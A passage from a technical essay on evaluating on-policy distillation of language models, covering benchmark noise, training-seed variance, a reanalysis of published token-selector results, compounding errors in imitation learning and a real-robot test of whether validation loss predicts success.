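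The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). If the checkpoints disagree on 20% of questions, detecting a 2-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.1996/0.0004 ≈ 3,900 questions. A 5-point difference takes about 620 and a 10-point difference about 150. With the 500 questions in MATH-500, the test can reliably detect differences of 5.6 points or more. The 20% assumption is realistic. In a GSM8K comparison by Yang and colleagues, the student's checkpoints from before and after training disagreed on 331 of 1,319 questions, or 25%.

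If two models disagree on 20% of a 30-question test, only six questions provide evidence about which model is better. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired right-or-wrong results, gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model. The p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03 if all six questions favour the same model, but 0.22 if only five do. One of Yang and colleagues' runs lost six questions on AIME24 and won none, so its 20-point drop was barely significant. Two of their other checkpoints fell below the untrained student on AIME24 but scored one question above it on AIME25, the next year's exam.

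Drawing several answers to each question helps up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into differences in difficulty between questions, Var(x), and randomness in the answers to a given question, which averages σ². With K answers per question,

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right).$$

If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Sampling four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance, but even unlimited sampling removes only two thirds of it. On 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 points with one answer per question, and more sampling cannot bring it below 5.3 because the remaining variance depends on the number of questions.

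### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Which parts of this noise matter depends on the claim. For a claim about a difference in benchmark accuracy, only the randomness in the answers matters. For a claim about generalized accuracy, the choice of questions matters too. A claim that one training method is better than another must also allow for variation between training runs, which repeated testing of one checkpoint cannot measure.

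An evaluation seed changes which tokens the software samples, but not the model's parameters or probabilities. A thousand repetitions would give a very precise estimate of that checkpoint's average score, but they would all share the effects of chance in a single training run. The margins in Wang and colleagues' benchmark results come from five evaluation seeds on one trained checkpoint. One AIME24 entry is 20.00 ± 0.01, so the score hardly changed between repetitions. That margin excludes the standard error from having only 30 questions, which is about 7 points, and any variation between training runs.

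The training seed determines random choices such as the starting values of newly added parameters, the order of the data and, in on-policy training, the responses the student learns from. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measures the seed's effect by changing only the seed and removing sampling noise by always taking the model's most likely token. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that evaluators usually report.

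The variation between training runs differs greatly from method to method. Lu and colleagues trained one recipe twice, and the two versions differed by 2.1 to 2.5 points on 608 mathematics questions. Repeating the test had reproduced their earlier scores exactly, so the difference came from training. Three runs of an earlier distillation recipe had varied by only 0.16 points on the same questions. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a variation of 0.3 points over three runs. In *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, a gain of about seven points appeared in all three training runs and was far larger than the variation between them. A developer therefore has to measure the variation for the recipe being used.

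On a small test, evaluation noise can look like training noise. Yang and colleagues trained one configuration with three seeds, and its accuracy on AIME24 changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points relative to the untrained student. The standard deviation of these changes is 10.2 points. Each change is the difference between two tests with one answer per question. Under Miller's assumption of evenly spread difficulty, randomness in the answers alone would give a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The untrained student's own score varied too, at 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% on three tests. We therefore can't tell from these results how much the training runs differed.

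Longer tests give a clearer comparison between training runs. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three training seeds of one recipe scored 46.2, 51.2 and 50.4 on AIME24, but averaged 38.1, 39.2 and 37.1 over four competitions. The third seed scored close to the best on AIME24 but had the lowest average.

The number of runs matters as much as the number of questions. Two runs about 2.3 points apart, as in Lu and colleagues' mathematics results, suggest a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points. Detecting a 2-point difference between two methods that vary this much, with 80% power, would take about ten runs of each, even on a test with unlimited questions. Few developers can afford that many runs, so they will often have to report a 2-point difference as undecided. Large effects need far fewer runs. Lu and colleagues' tool-calling gain was 16.4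 points with one seed and 18.2 with the other, so its direction is clear.

Heineman and colleagues offer a way to identify noisy benchmarks from a single training run, which takes less compute than repeating the training. They trained ten models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these runs were largely the same ones whose scores varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints also made rankings slightly more reliable. Neither method replaces repeated training, because if a run settles on a poor solution, all its late checkpoints will reflect it.

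### Comparing the two measures across runs

The basic result is the paired difference between the method and its control on each measure. With several runs that share the same student, teacher, prompts, budget and context bank, a rank correlation can measure the diagnostic's predictive validity. A common choice is Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of runs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It needs a good number of runs, because with four, perfect agreement occurs by chance once in 24 times, and with ten, any value between about −0.5 and 0.5 is compatible with no relationship.

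Noise in the benchmark also limits how high a correlation can go. Duan calls this limit the noise ceiling and estimated it from eighteen post-trained versions of two small base models, most of them released by other research groups. The study covers problems that the base model solved in at most about 10% of attempts, and measures how much each run raised the success rate on each problem. To build the ceiling, Duan divided the runs into two halves, averaged the gains on each problem within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. Repeating this for every possible division gives an average correlation r. An average over all the runs is less noisy than one over half of them, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts r upwards:

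$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \sqrt{R}.$$

R is the reliability, the share of variance in the averaged gains that comes from what the runs have in common. Even a perfect predictor of that common part would have a correlation of only √R with the averaged gains.

After Duan removed closely related runs, the ceilings for the two base models were 0.89 and 0.90. The second ceiling, based on eight independent runs, corresponds to R = 0.81 and a correlation between halves of about 0.68. So training by different groups with different methods tends to improve performance on the same problems. But which problems improve depends on the base model, since the gains on the two base models correlated at only 0.25.

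The best signal available before training explained only 30% and 24% of the explainable variance, which is the squared correlation divided by R. The average likelihood that the base model gave to a correct solution, itself a score on fixed text, correlated with the gains at only 0.26 and 0.18. The gains of a single existing checkpoint from another group of related models predicted those of a new run better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined.

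The ceilings near 0.9 apply to gains averaged over several runs. In a single run, the part common to all runs accounts for only 28% and 36% of the variance, so by the same reasoning a signal from before training can reach a correlation of at most about 0.53 or 0.60. A fixed-context gain has a higher ceiling because it is measured on the trained model and can reflect what is peculiar to that run. Its correlation is then limited only by randomness in the answers. With Duan's 64 answers per problem, that randomness made up 5% and 7% of the variance, for a ceiling of about 0.97. With one answer per problem, the ceiling would fall below 0.5, so even an excellent diagnostic would look weak.

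The same limit applies to rankings of whole runs. If the true differences between runs are only as large as the noise in their scores, the reliability is 0.5 and the ceiling on the correlation is about 0.71, so a correlation of 0.6 between loss and benchmark would be close to the best possible.

### Comparing models with different preparation

Comparing models from different developers has a further problem, because some may have been trained on more material that resembles the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) reduce this problem by giving every model the same training on a benchmark's training set before testing it on that benchmark. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ordered 88% of model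 pairs the same way on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The study also compared benchmark rankings with rankings by loss on recent documents that none of the models could have seen in their original training. The average tau was 0.48 without the extra training and 0.74 with it. Loss before the extra training predicted benchmark rankings after it with a tau of 0.78 for models without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Lower loss is therefore a fair guide to which base model will do well after further training, but a poor guide to which finished model does better now.

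A developer choosing a student to train further should give the candidates the same preparation before comparing them. Someone who will release a model as it stands needs its direct score, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping direct evaluation for that purpose. Checkpoints of one student that trained on the same prompts already have similar preparation, so this step probably adds less there. The evidence is limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters. Because 22 of the 24 benchmarks scored the likelihood of given answers, the results also provide little evidence about long written solutions.

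### A reporting template

The right-hand column fills in the template for an imaginary token selector, with invented figures.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim, fixed before training | Training on the selected 10% of tokens gives higher MATH-500 accuracy than training on a random 10% |
| Checkpoints | Untrained student; control and selector after 300 steps on the same prompts; final checkpoint of each run |
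| Context bank | Responses by the untrained student to 300 held-out prompts; forward KL over the full vocabulary |
| Same-context loss | Untrained 0.42 nats, control 0.31, selector 0.27; selector ahead by 0.04 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06, clustered by prompt) |
| Test settings | One answer per question, temperature 0.6, limit of 16,384 tokens, boxed answers; 2% cut off, 98% readable |
| Accuracy, first training seed | Untrained 72.6%, control 75.0%, selector 76.2% |
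| Paired difference from control | +1.2 points (−2.7 to 5.1); selector alone correct on 53 questions, control alone on 47 |
| Smallest detectable difference | 5.6 points at 80% power |
| All three training seeds | +1.2, +2.6 and −0.4 points; mean +1.1 (−2.6 to 4.9) |
| Harder test and outside test | AIME24 +3.3 points (one question); HumanEval −0.6 points (one question) |
| Rank correlation | None, since there are only two methods |
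| Conclusion | The selector brings the student closer to the teacher on this bank; the tests are too small to show whether it raises accuracy |

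## Comparing the two rankings: a worked example

Wang and colleagues published both fixed-context gains and benchmark scores for several token selectors. Their tables allow a first test of whether the selector that brings a student closest to its teacher on stored contexts also gives it the highest benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues did not correlate the gains with the scores, so the correlations, counts and noise estimates below are new calculations from the published numbers.

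### Seven selectors

Each selector keeps a small share of the positions in the student's responses and applies the distillation loss only to those. Wang and colleagues' rule, which this section calls the teachability selector, keeps the positions with the most learnable disagreement, and a variant also uses student entropy. Competing selectors keep the positions with the largest KL divergence, those with the highest entropy, or, following *TIP*, those where either entropy or divergence is high. Two more rules choose only from positions where the student is confident and the teacher strongly disagrees.

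The gains come from students trained on about 3% or 5% of positions. The benchmark scores come from students trained on 10% of positions and give equal weight to AIME24, AIME25, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (instruction-following).

| Selector | Gain at 3% | Gain at 5% | Benchmark average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachability | 0.047 | 0.049 | 54.65 |
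| Largest KL | 0.033 | 0.036 | 53.76 |
| Entropy or divergence | 0.023 | 0.026 | 53.62 |
| Teachability plus entropy | 0.021 | 0.016 | 54.10 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | not reported |
| Entropy | 0.018 | 0.009 | 53.39 |
| Confident, high disagreement, high compatibility | 0.016 | 0.009 | 53.32 |
| Confident, high disagreement | 0.010 | 0.002 | 52.46 |

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. If d is the difference between a selector's two ranks and n is the number of selectors,

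$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Seven selectors remain after excluding random selection, which has no benchmark score. Teachability plus entropy is fourth by gain at 3% but second on the benchmarks, which pushes two others down one place each. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/336 ≈ 0.89. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would agree at least this well about once in 160 times. The correlation is still 0.83 without the winner, the teachability selector.

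An eighth selector, which used compatibility alone, had the second-highest benchmark average (54.19), but Wang and colleagues do not report its gain. If that gain was low, the agreement across all eight selectors is weaker than 0.89.

### Four teacher–student pairs and two budgets

Wang and colleagues report benchmark averages for four of the selectors in several teacher–student pairs. The columns below are ordered from highest gain to lowest, so if the two rankings agreed perfectly, the scores would fall with each column from left to right.

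| Teacher and student | Tokens kept | Teachability | Entropy or divergence | Teachability plus entropy | Entropy | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 44.89 | 43.05 | 42.32 | 41.46 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B | 10% | 56.87 | 56.81 | 56.52 | 56.69 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-4B | 10% | 54.65 | 53.62 | 54.10 | 53.39 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 30.62 | 28.11 | 30.28 | 19.94 | 0.8 |
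| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B | 5% | 57.35 | 56.20 | 57.89 | 56.95 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-4B | 5% | 53.58 | 53.83 | 54.47 | 53.56 | 0.2 |

The 8B teacher in this table had additional reinforcement learning. At 10%, the two rankings agree well in every pair, but with only four selectors, a correlation of 0.8 or more occurs by chance one time in six.

At the 5% budget, the two rankings no longer agree. Teachability plus entropy has the best benchmark average with both teachers, but its gain at that budget (0.016) is smaller than random selection's (0.021). A developer who used the diagnostic to choose which selectors to benchmark would have dropped teachability plus entropy.

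The disagreement at 5% is awkward because this is the only budget at which both measures come from students trained on the same share of positions. The correlations at 10% compare the scores of students trained on 10% of positions with the gains of students trained on 3% or 5%. Wang and colleagues report a gain at 10% only for the teachability selector. That gain is 0.035, just below the largest-KL rule's gain at 5%, so the gains could rank differently at 10%.

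### How many tokens to keep

The diagnostic might also help a developer choose how much of each response to train on. The published figures for the teachability selector are below.

| Tokens kept | Gain | Benchmark average, 8B teacher | Benchmark average, 14B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.034 | | |
| 3% | 0.047 | | |
| 5% | 0.049 | 57.35 | 53.58 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 56.87 | 54.65 |
| 30% | | 57.28 | 52.81 |
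| 50% | | 57.90 | 52.16 |
| 100% (full distillation) | | 53.71 | 54.64 |

The gain peaks when the share of tokens is between 3% and 5%, while the benchmark average is highest at 50% with the 8B teacher and at 10% with the 14B teacher. However, only the 5% and 10% shares have values for both measures. From 5% to 10%, the gain falls by 0.014. The benchmark average also falls with the 8B teacher, by 0.5 points, but rises by 1.1 points with the 14B teacher. The fall in the gain is uncertain because the value at 10% has a margin of ±0.013.

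Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the selected tokens matters more than their number, and that the best share of tokens to select depends on the teacher, the student and the benchmarks. The second conclusion fits the table well, and it means that a budget chosen by gain for one teacher-student pair may be wrong for another.

### When distillation lowers the score

For the pair with a DeepSeek teacher and a Qwen2.5 student, full distillation scored 28.76, below the untrained student's 29.98. Two of the four selectors in the table, the entropy-or-divergence rule and the entropy rule, also scored below the untrained student. The correlation with gain is still 0.8, because a rank correlation reflects only the order of the selectors, not whether any of them improves on the untrained student.

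The training prompts in this experiment were mathematical, yet every distilled student did worse on MATH-500 than the untrained student, which scored 56.31. The drop was 1 point with the teachability selector and 43 with the entropy selector. The student's average score with the teachability selector still rose by 0.6 points, mainly because of higher scores on programming and science questions. Wang and colleagues publish no gains for this pair, so it is unclear whether these students moved closer to their teacher while getting worse at mathematics.

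### Are the score differences larger than chance?

Many of the gaps in these tables are smaller than one point. With the 8B teacher, the four selectors at 10% score within 0.35 points of one another, and the teachability selector leads by 0.06.

A rough calculation suggests that gaps this small could be due to chance. Suppose that four checkpoints are equally good, but sampling alone makes any two of them differ on 20% of questions. With five answers per question, their six-benchmark averages would typically span about 1.4 points. About four fifths of the variance would come from the two short AIME exams, which count as much as the larger tests. The results for the 8B and 14B teachers at 10% and the 14B teacher at 5% therefore look like noise, and the 8B teacher's results at 5% span only slightly more, at 1.7 points. Only the 4B and DeepSeek teachers' results have clearly larger spans, of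 3.4 and 10.7 points. Chance could therefore explain the poor agreement at 5% and some of the good agreement at 10%.

The real noise may be greater, because the reported scores may be averages of two runs rather than five. Wang and colleagues describe five evaluation seeds, so an average on a 30-question exam must be a multiple of 1/150, or 0.67 points. About 30 of the 48 AIME averages in their main results are not, including 11.67, 15.00 and 18.34. Two runs would account for 44 of the 48, and often for the printed margin too. For example, one run with four correct answers and one with five give the table's 15.00 ± 1.67. If all six benchmarks had two runs instead of five, the typical chance span would rise to about 2.2 points.

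None of these estimates includes variation between training runs. It is possible to establish differences of this size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, tested a selector that keeps 10% of positions in a related form of distillation, which transfers what a small model learned from reinforcement learning to another model. They drew 32 answers to each of 93 held-out problems and repeated the comparison in eight settings. The average improvement over training on every position was 0.95 points, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.54. In single settings it ranged from zero to 1.7 points, so a developer who ran only one setting could have reached quite different conclusions depending on which one, even with 32 answers per problem.

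### Which models the figures belong to

The caption of the seven-selector comparison table names the 8B teacher, but this is probably a mistake. Four of the selectors also appear in the main results, and their rows in the table are identical to the 14B teacher's rows there, including the margins on each benchmark. The 8B teacher's averages for these selectors are 2.2 to 3.3 points higher. If the caption is wrong, the correlation of 0.89 describes the 14B pair and is partly based on the same results as the 0.8 already calculated for that pair.

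The diagnostic gains were all measured on Qwen3-1.7B, but three of the four benchmark pairs train a larger student. For those three pairs, the correlations show at most that gains measured on one student predict the benchmark order for another. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether a student that learned more on its own bank also answers better. The only benchmark pair with Qwen3-1.7B is the one with perfect agreement, which is mildly encouraging, although four selectors are too few for it to mean much.

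### Which benchmarks agree with the gain

A six-benchmark average can agree with the diagnostic even when MATH-500, the most relevant benchmark, does not. Among the seven selectors, the correlation between gain and MATH-500 score is −0.32. The entropy selector has the highest MATH-500 score (84.0), and the teachability selector has the second lowest (82.5). All seven scores lie within 1.6 points, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. In the other three pairs, with four selectors each, the correlation with MATH-500 is between 0.6 and 0.8.

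Most of the spread in the average comes from instruction-following. The top and bottom selectors differ by 2.19 points, and IFEval alone accounts for 1.40 of them. Without IFEval, the correlation with gain is still 0.86, but the spread among the seven selectors shrinks to one point. It is hard to see why closeness to the teacher on mathematical text should show up mainly in an instruction-following test. Chance differences between single training runs are one possible explanation.

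Wang and colleagues also ran a small test, which they treat as secondary, on harder mathematics problems. This is their only published benchmark result that includes random selection. The figures below are unweighted averages over seven topics, which may contain different numbers of problems.

| Selector | Gain at 3% | Average change from the untrained student, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible disagreement | 0.025 | +1.0 |
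| Entropy or divergence | 0.023 | +0.8 |
| Teachability plus entropy | 0.021 | +0.2 |
| Teachability | 0.047 | 0.0 |
| Random | 0.021 | −0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.018 | −0.3 |

The correlation is about 0.6, but the selector with by far the largest gain comes fourth. The rule that deliberately picks incompatible disagreement, which Wang and colleagues expected students to find hard to learn, comes first. The differences are again small, but this test gives no evidence that doubling the gain doubles the improvement in answers, or even reliably increases it.

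### Other groups' results with the same selectors

Two other groups tested some of these selectors, and their rankings differ. In *TIP*, which also distilled a reinforcement-trained Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-4B, entropy selection at 10% scored 5.9 points lower than full distillation on MATH-500 (70.8 against 76.7). Wang and colleagues found that it scored 0.8 points higher than full distillation (85.5 against 84.7). In *TIP*, entropy selection did best on MATH-500 and AIME24 at a 50% budget, but 50% gave the lowest six-benchmark average of the four budgets Wang and colleagues tried with this teacher. The two groups' full-distillation scores are 8 points apart, so their set-ups clearly differed. One known difference is that *TIP* draws positions at random with probabilities proportional to entropy.

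*DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reran the teachability selector with random selection as a control. The students were Qwen3 base models, which had no instruction tuning. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher and student | Tokens kept | Random | Entropy or divergence | Teachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 0.6B | 20% | 9.4 | 16.3 | 2.7 |
| 4B, 0.6B | 40% | 17.5 | 18.8 | 4.1 |
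| 4B, 1.7B | 20% | 10.6 | 25.7 | 18.9 |
| 4B, 1.7B | 40% | 27.5 | 29.0 | 3.6 |
| 8B, 0.6B | 20% | 9.0 | 18.3 | 3.3 |
| 8B, 0.6B | 40% | 19.1 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| 8B, 1.7B | 20% | 27.3 | 30.6 | 33.4 |
| 8B, 1.7B | 40% | 31.3 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

The teachability selector scored below random selection in five of the eight comparisons. It beat the entropy-or-divergence rule only with the 8B teacher and the 1.7B student, where it also slightly outperformed full distillation (32.9). Most of these gaps are far too large to be explained by sampling variation, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' tables. Scores as low as 2.7, where full distillation reached 19.4, suggest that some runs failed outright.

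These results do not refute those of Wang and colleagues, because the rerun used different students, larger budgets and responses of at most 1,024 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues adapted the selector to keep a fixed share of each response. Zhao and colleagues also did not measure fixed-context gains, which might have identified the failing runs early or might have looked healthy even in students that could no longer solve problems.

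In the published tables, the two selectors limited to confident positions came last on both measures, which gives some reason to use the gain as an early warning about weak selectors. The tables do not justify using the gain to choose between the leading selectors, set the token budget, or skip benchmarks for a new teacher–student pair.

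## When the model reaches contexts the bank does not contain

In use, a model's own mistakes can lead it to contexts unlike any in the bank. The loss on the bank does not measure how the model continues from those contexts, which is one reason a student can move closer to its teacher on stored text without scoring higher on a benchmark.

### An example over 1,000 tokens

Suppose a task takes 1,000 tokens and the earlier checkpoint has a 0.05% chance of making a first serious error at each one. After going wrong, it recovers in 60% of cases, for instance by noticing a bad sum and redoing it. Otherwise the answer is wrong. With ε for the error rate, r for the recovery rate and T for the number of tokens, the probability of success is

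$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^T + \big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big]\,r .$$

The earlier checkpoint makes no errors in 60.6% of attempts and recovers in 60% of the rest, so it succeeds in about 84% of attempts. The later checkpoint has a lower error rate, 0.04%, and makes no errors in 67.0% of attempts. But its recovery rate has fallen to 30%, so it succeeds in only about 77% of attempts.

A bank of correct solutions contains only contexts without errors. On such a bank, the later checkpoint looks a fifth better than the earlier one. To match the earlier checkpoint in actual use, it would need a recovery rate of at least 52%, but the recovery rate doesn't affect any score on that bank. The formula allows one chance of recovery per response. If the model could recover from each error separately, success would still fall from 82% to 76%.

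A bank written by the student's earlier checkpoint is better in this respect. At that checkpoint's error rate, about 21% of the positions in its responses would come after an error. But the later checkpoint may make different errors.

### How quickly errors can compound

The standard analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, such as a driver's steering. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its errors can compound, because the policy's actions influence the inputs it receives later. Let ε be the policy's average error rate on the situations the expert encountered, and let each of the T steps cost between 0 and 1. The total cost J of the learned policy π then satisfies

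$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where π* is the expert. The chance that the policy has made a mistake by any given step is at most Tε, and after a mistake each step may cost up to 1. Adding this up over T steps gives T²ε. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the extra cost.

This is a worst case, but it can occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If it always receives the correct previous item, it errs with probability ε. If it receives its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes is

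$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The same formula describes a model in which each slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip reverses it. With ε = 0.05% and T = 1,000, the model averages half a mistake per sequence when tested on correct inputs and about 184 when running on its own output. The upper bound is 500.

Ross and colleagues also showed what changes if the learner trains on situations it reaches itself. Their method, DAgger (for dataset aggregation), first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations and then runs it. The expert labels every situation the policy reached with the right action, these examples join the training data, and the policy trains again on everything collected so far. The guarantee then depends on ε measured on the learner's own situations:

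$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon .$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If some mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. ε now reflects the learner's own ability to recover, because it covers the situations that follow the learner's mistakes. In the 1,000-token example, losing the ability to recover would have shown up as a higher error rate.

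On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, with the teacher as the expert, although a teacher's guidance may be of little use once the student's prefix is wrong. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) explain in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the method also usually omits part of the gradient. The full gradient of the on-policy loss has two parts. One improves the student's predictions at the contexts it has reached, and the other accounts for each token's effect on the loss at later contexts. Most implementations drop the second part because estimates of it are very noisy. The student therefore learns to match the teacher at the contexts it reaches, but gets no direct signal to avoid contexts where it matches the teacher badly.

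### When the length of the task stops mattering

The T²ε bound seems to make behaviour cloning a poor choice for any long task, yet ordinary language-model training is a form of behaviour cloning and produces models that write long texts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the quadratic penalty disappears. The learner must minimise the log loss, which is the usual cross-entropy on the expert's actions, and the set Π of models it chooses from must include the expert. If the expert is deterministic, then after n complete demonstrations the learner's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

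$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where R is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task does not appear. When only the final answer earns a reward, R is 1, and a longer task needs no more demonstrations. When every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

The proof uses the probability that learner and expert choose differently at least once during a whole response. This probability is the same whichever of them produces the response, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. A learner that rarely departs from the expert anywhere in a demonstration will therefore also rarely depart from it when working alone.

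Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training does better than log-loss cloning on every set of models. Consulting the expert can still help if each step has its own parameters, but a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as tasks got longer. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

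These results don't make a low average loss on a context bank any safer to rely on. Foster and colleagues use the number of demonstrations to bound the chance of any disagreement in a whole response. Ross and Bagnell's analysis still applies to someone who knows only the average error per token. In the example, an error rate of 0.05% per token means a 39% chance of at least one error per response.

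The conditions also fit distillation imperfectly. A teacher that samples its tokens is not deterministic, so the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length if every step earns a reward, though not if only the final answer does. A small student also usually can't reproduce a large teacher exactly. Rohatgi and Block (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when models cannot represent their target, their errors under next-token prediction grow with sequence length, relative to those of the best available model. For any objective of the next-token type, this factor is at least proportional to the length in the worst case.

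The problem is worse for robots. Their actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, so a learner almost never matches the expert exactly and the argument about the first disagreement fails. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which, for any smooth, deterministic imitator, the ratio of error in use to error on the expert's data grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. In these tasks, the demonstrations do not show which of two systems the learner is in, and copying the expert closely on the recorded data makes one of them unstable.

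In a simulation of such a system, a policy that did nothing eventually outperformed all the trained ones. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise, accumulated less error than plain behaviour cloning. Action chunking, which means committing to several actions at a time (here four or eight), reduced the error further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking and more varied demonstrations.

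### A test on a real robot

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared errors on stored demonstrations with results on a physical arm. The task was to pick up a green ball from among two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study covers four policies: ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5. The last two start from pretrained models. Each policy trained on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. Diffusion Policy also trained on a copy of the data trimmed of the idle moments before the demonstrator's first movement, which makes five model lines.

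The context bank consisted of 25 demonstrations that no policy had trained on. The main measure was action error, the average gap between the joint positions a policy predicts and those the demonstrator commanded, over the steps the robot would carry out before planning again. Cowling compared the action error of 82 checkpoints with the results of 930 rollouts from ten standard ball placements.

More demonstrations improved both success and action error. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. Action error fell by 31% to 40% between 12 and 200 demonstrations in the model lines where Cowling compared the two. The table shows the rank correlations between action error and success. A useful measure should have a strongly negative correlation, since lower error should go with more success.

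| Model line | Checkpoints | All checkpoints | Expected from amount of data alone (95% range) | Same amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

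For the fourth column, Cowling simulated rollouts in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on how many demonstrations it had trained on. The simulated correlations were about as strong as the real ones. Action error had correlations between −0.95 and −0.99 with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Among checkpoints trained on the same amount of data, the correlation between action error and success disappeared. Action error therefore added little information about success beyond the number of demonstrations.

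The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, and a success rate from ten rollouts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, which could hide a modest relationship. Still, the SmolVLA results suggest that action error can miss large differences in behavior. After 200 demonstrations, its four training seeds differed by about 1% in action error, but the arm moved at all in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

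#### The wrong order across policies

When Cowling ranked the five model lines after 200 demonstrations, action error and success had a correlation of +0.90, so lines with lower error tended to succeed less often. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

With only five lines, a correlation this high arises by chance about once in 24 times. The comparison is also uneven. Errors grow with distance into the future, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have the same span, 50 steps. Their errors after 200 demonstrations were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. This pair shows that policies with similar action error can differ greatly in performance, but it is only slight evidence that the measure ranks policies backwards.

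#### The arm that never moved

Most of the difference between SmolVLA and π0.5 comes from failures in which the arm never leaves its rest position. This happened in 96% of rollouts with the untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 47% with SmolVLA and 9% with the trimmed Diffusion Policy. It never happened with ACT or π0.5.

No recorded demonstration contains this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The most similar frames come from the idle period at the start, where holding still is correct, so a policy inclined to hold still scores well on them. On the robot, holding still leaves the camera image unchanged, so the policy receives the same input again and can remain stuck until time runs out. In Ross and colleagues' terms, the error rate is low in the situations the expert encounters but close to 100% in those the learner reaches by itself.

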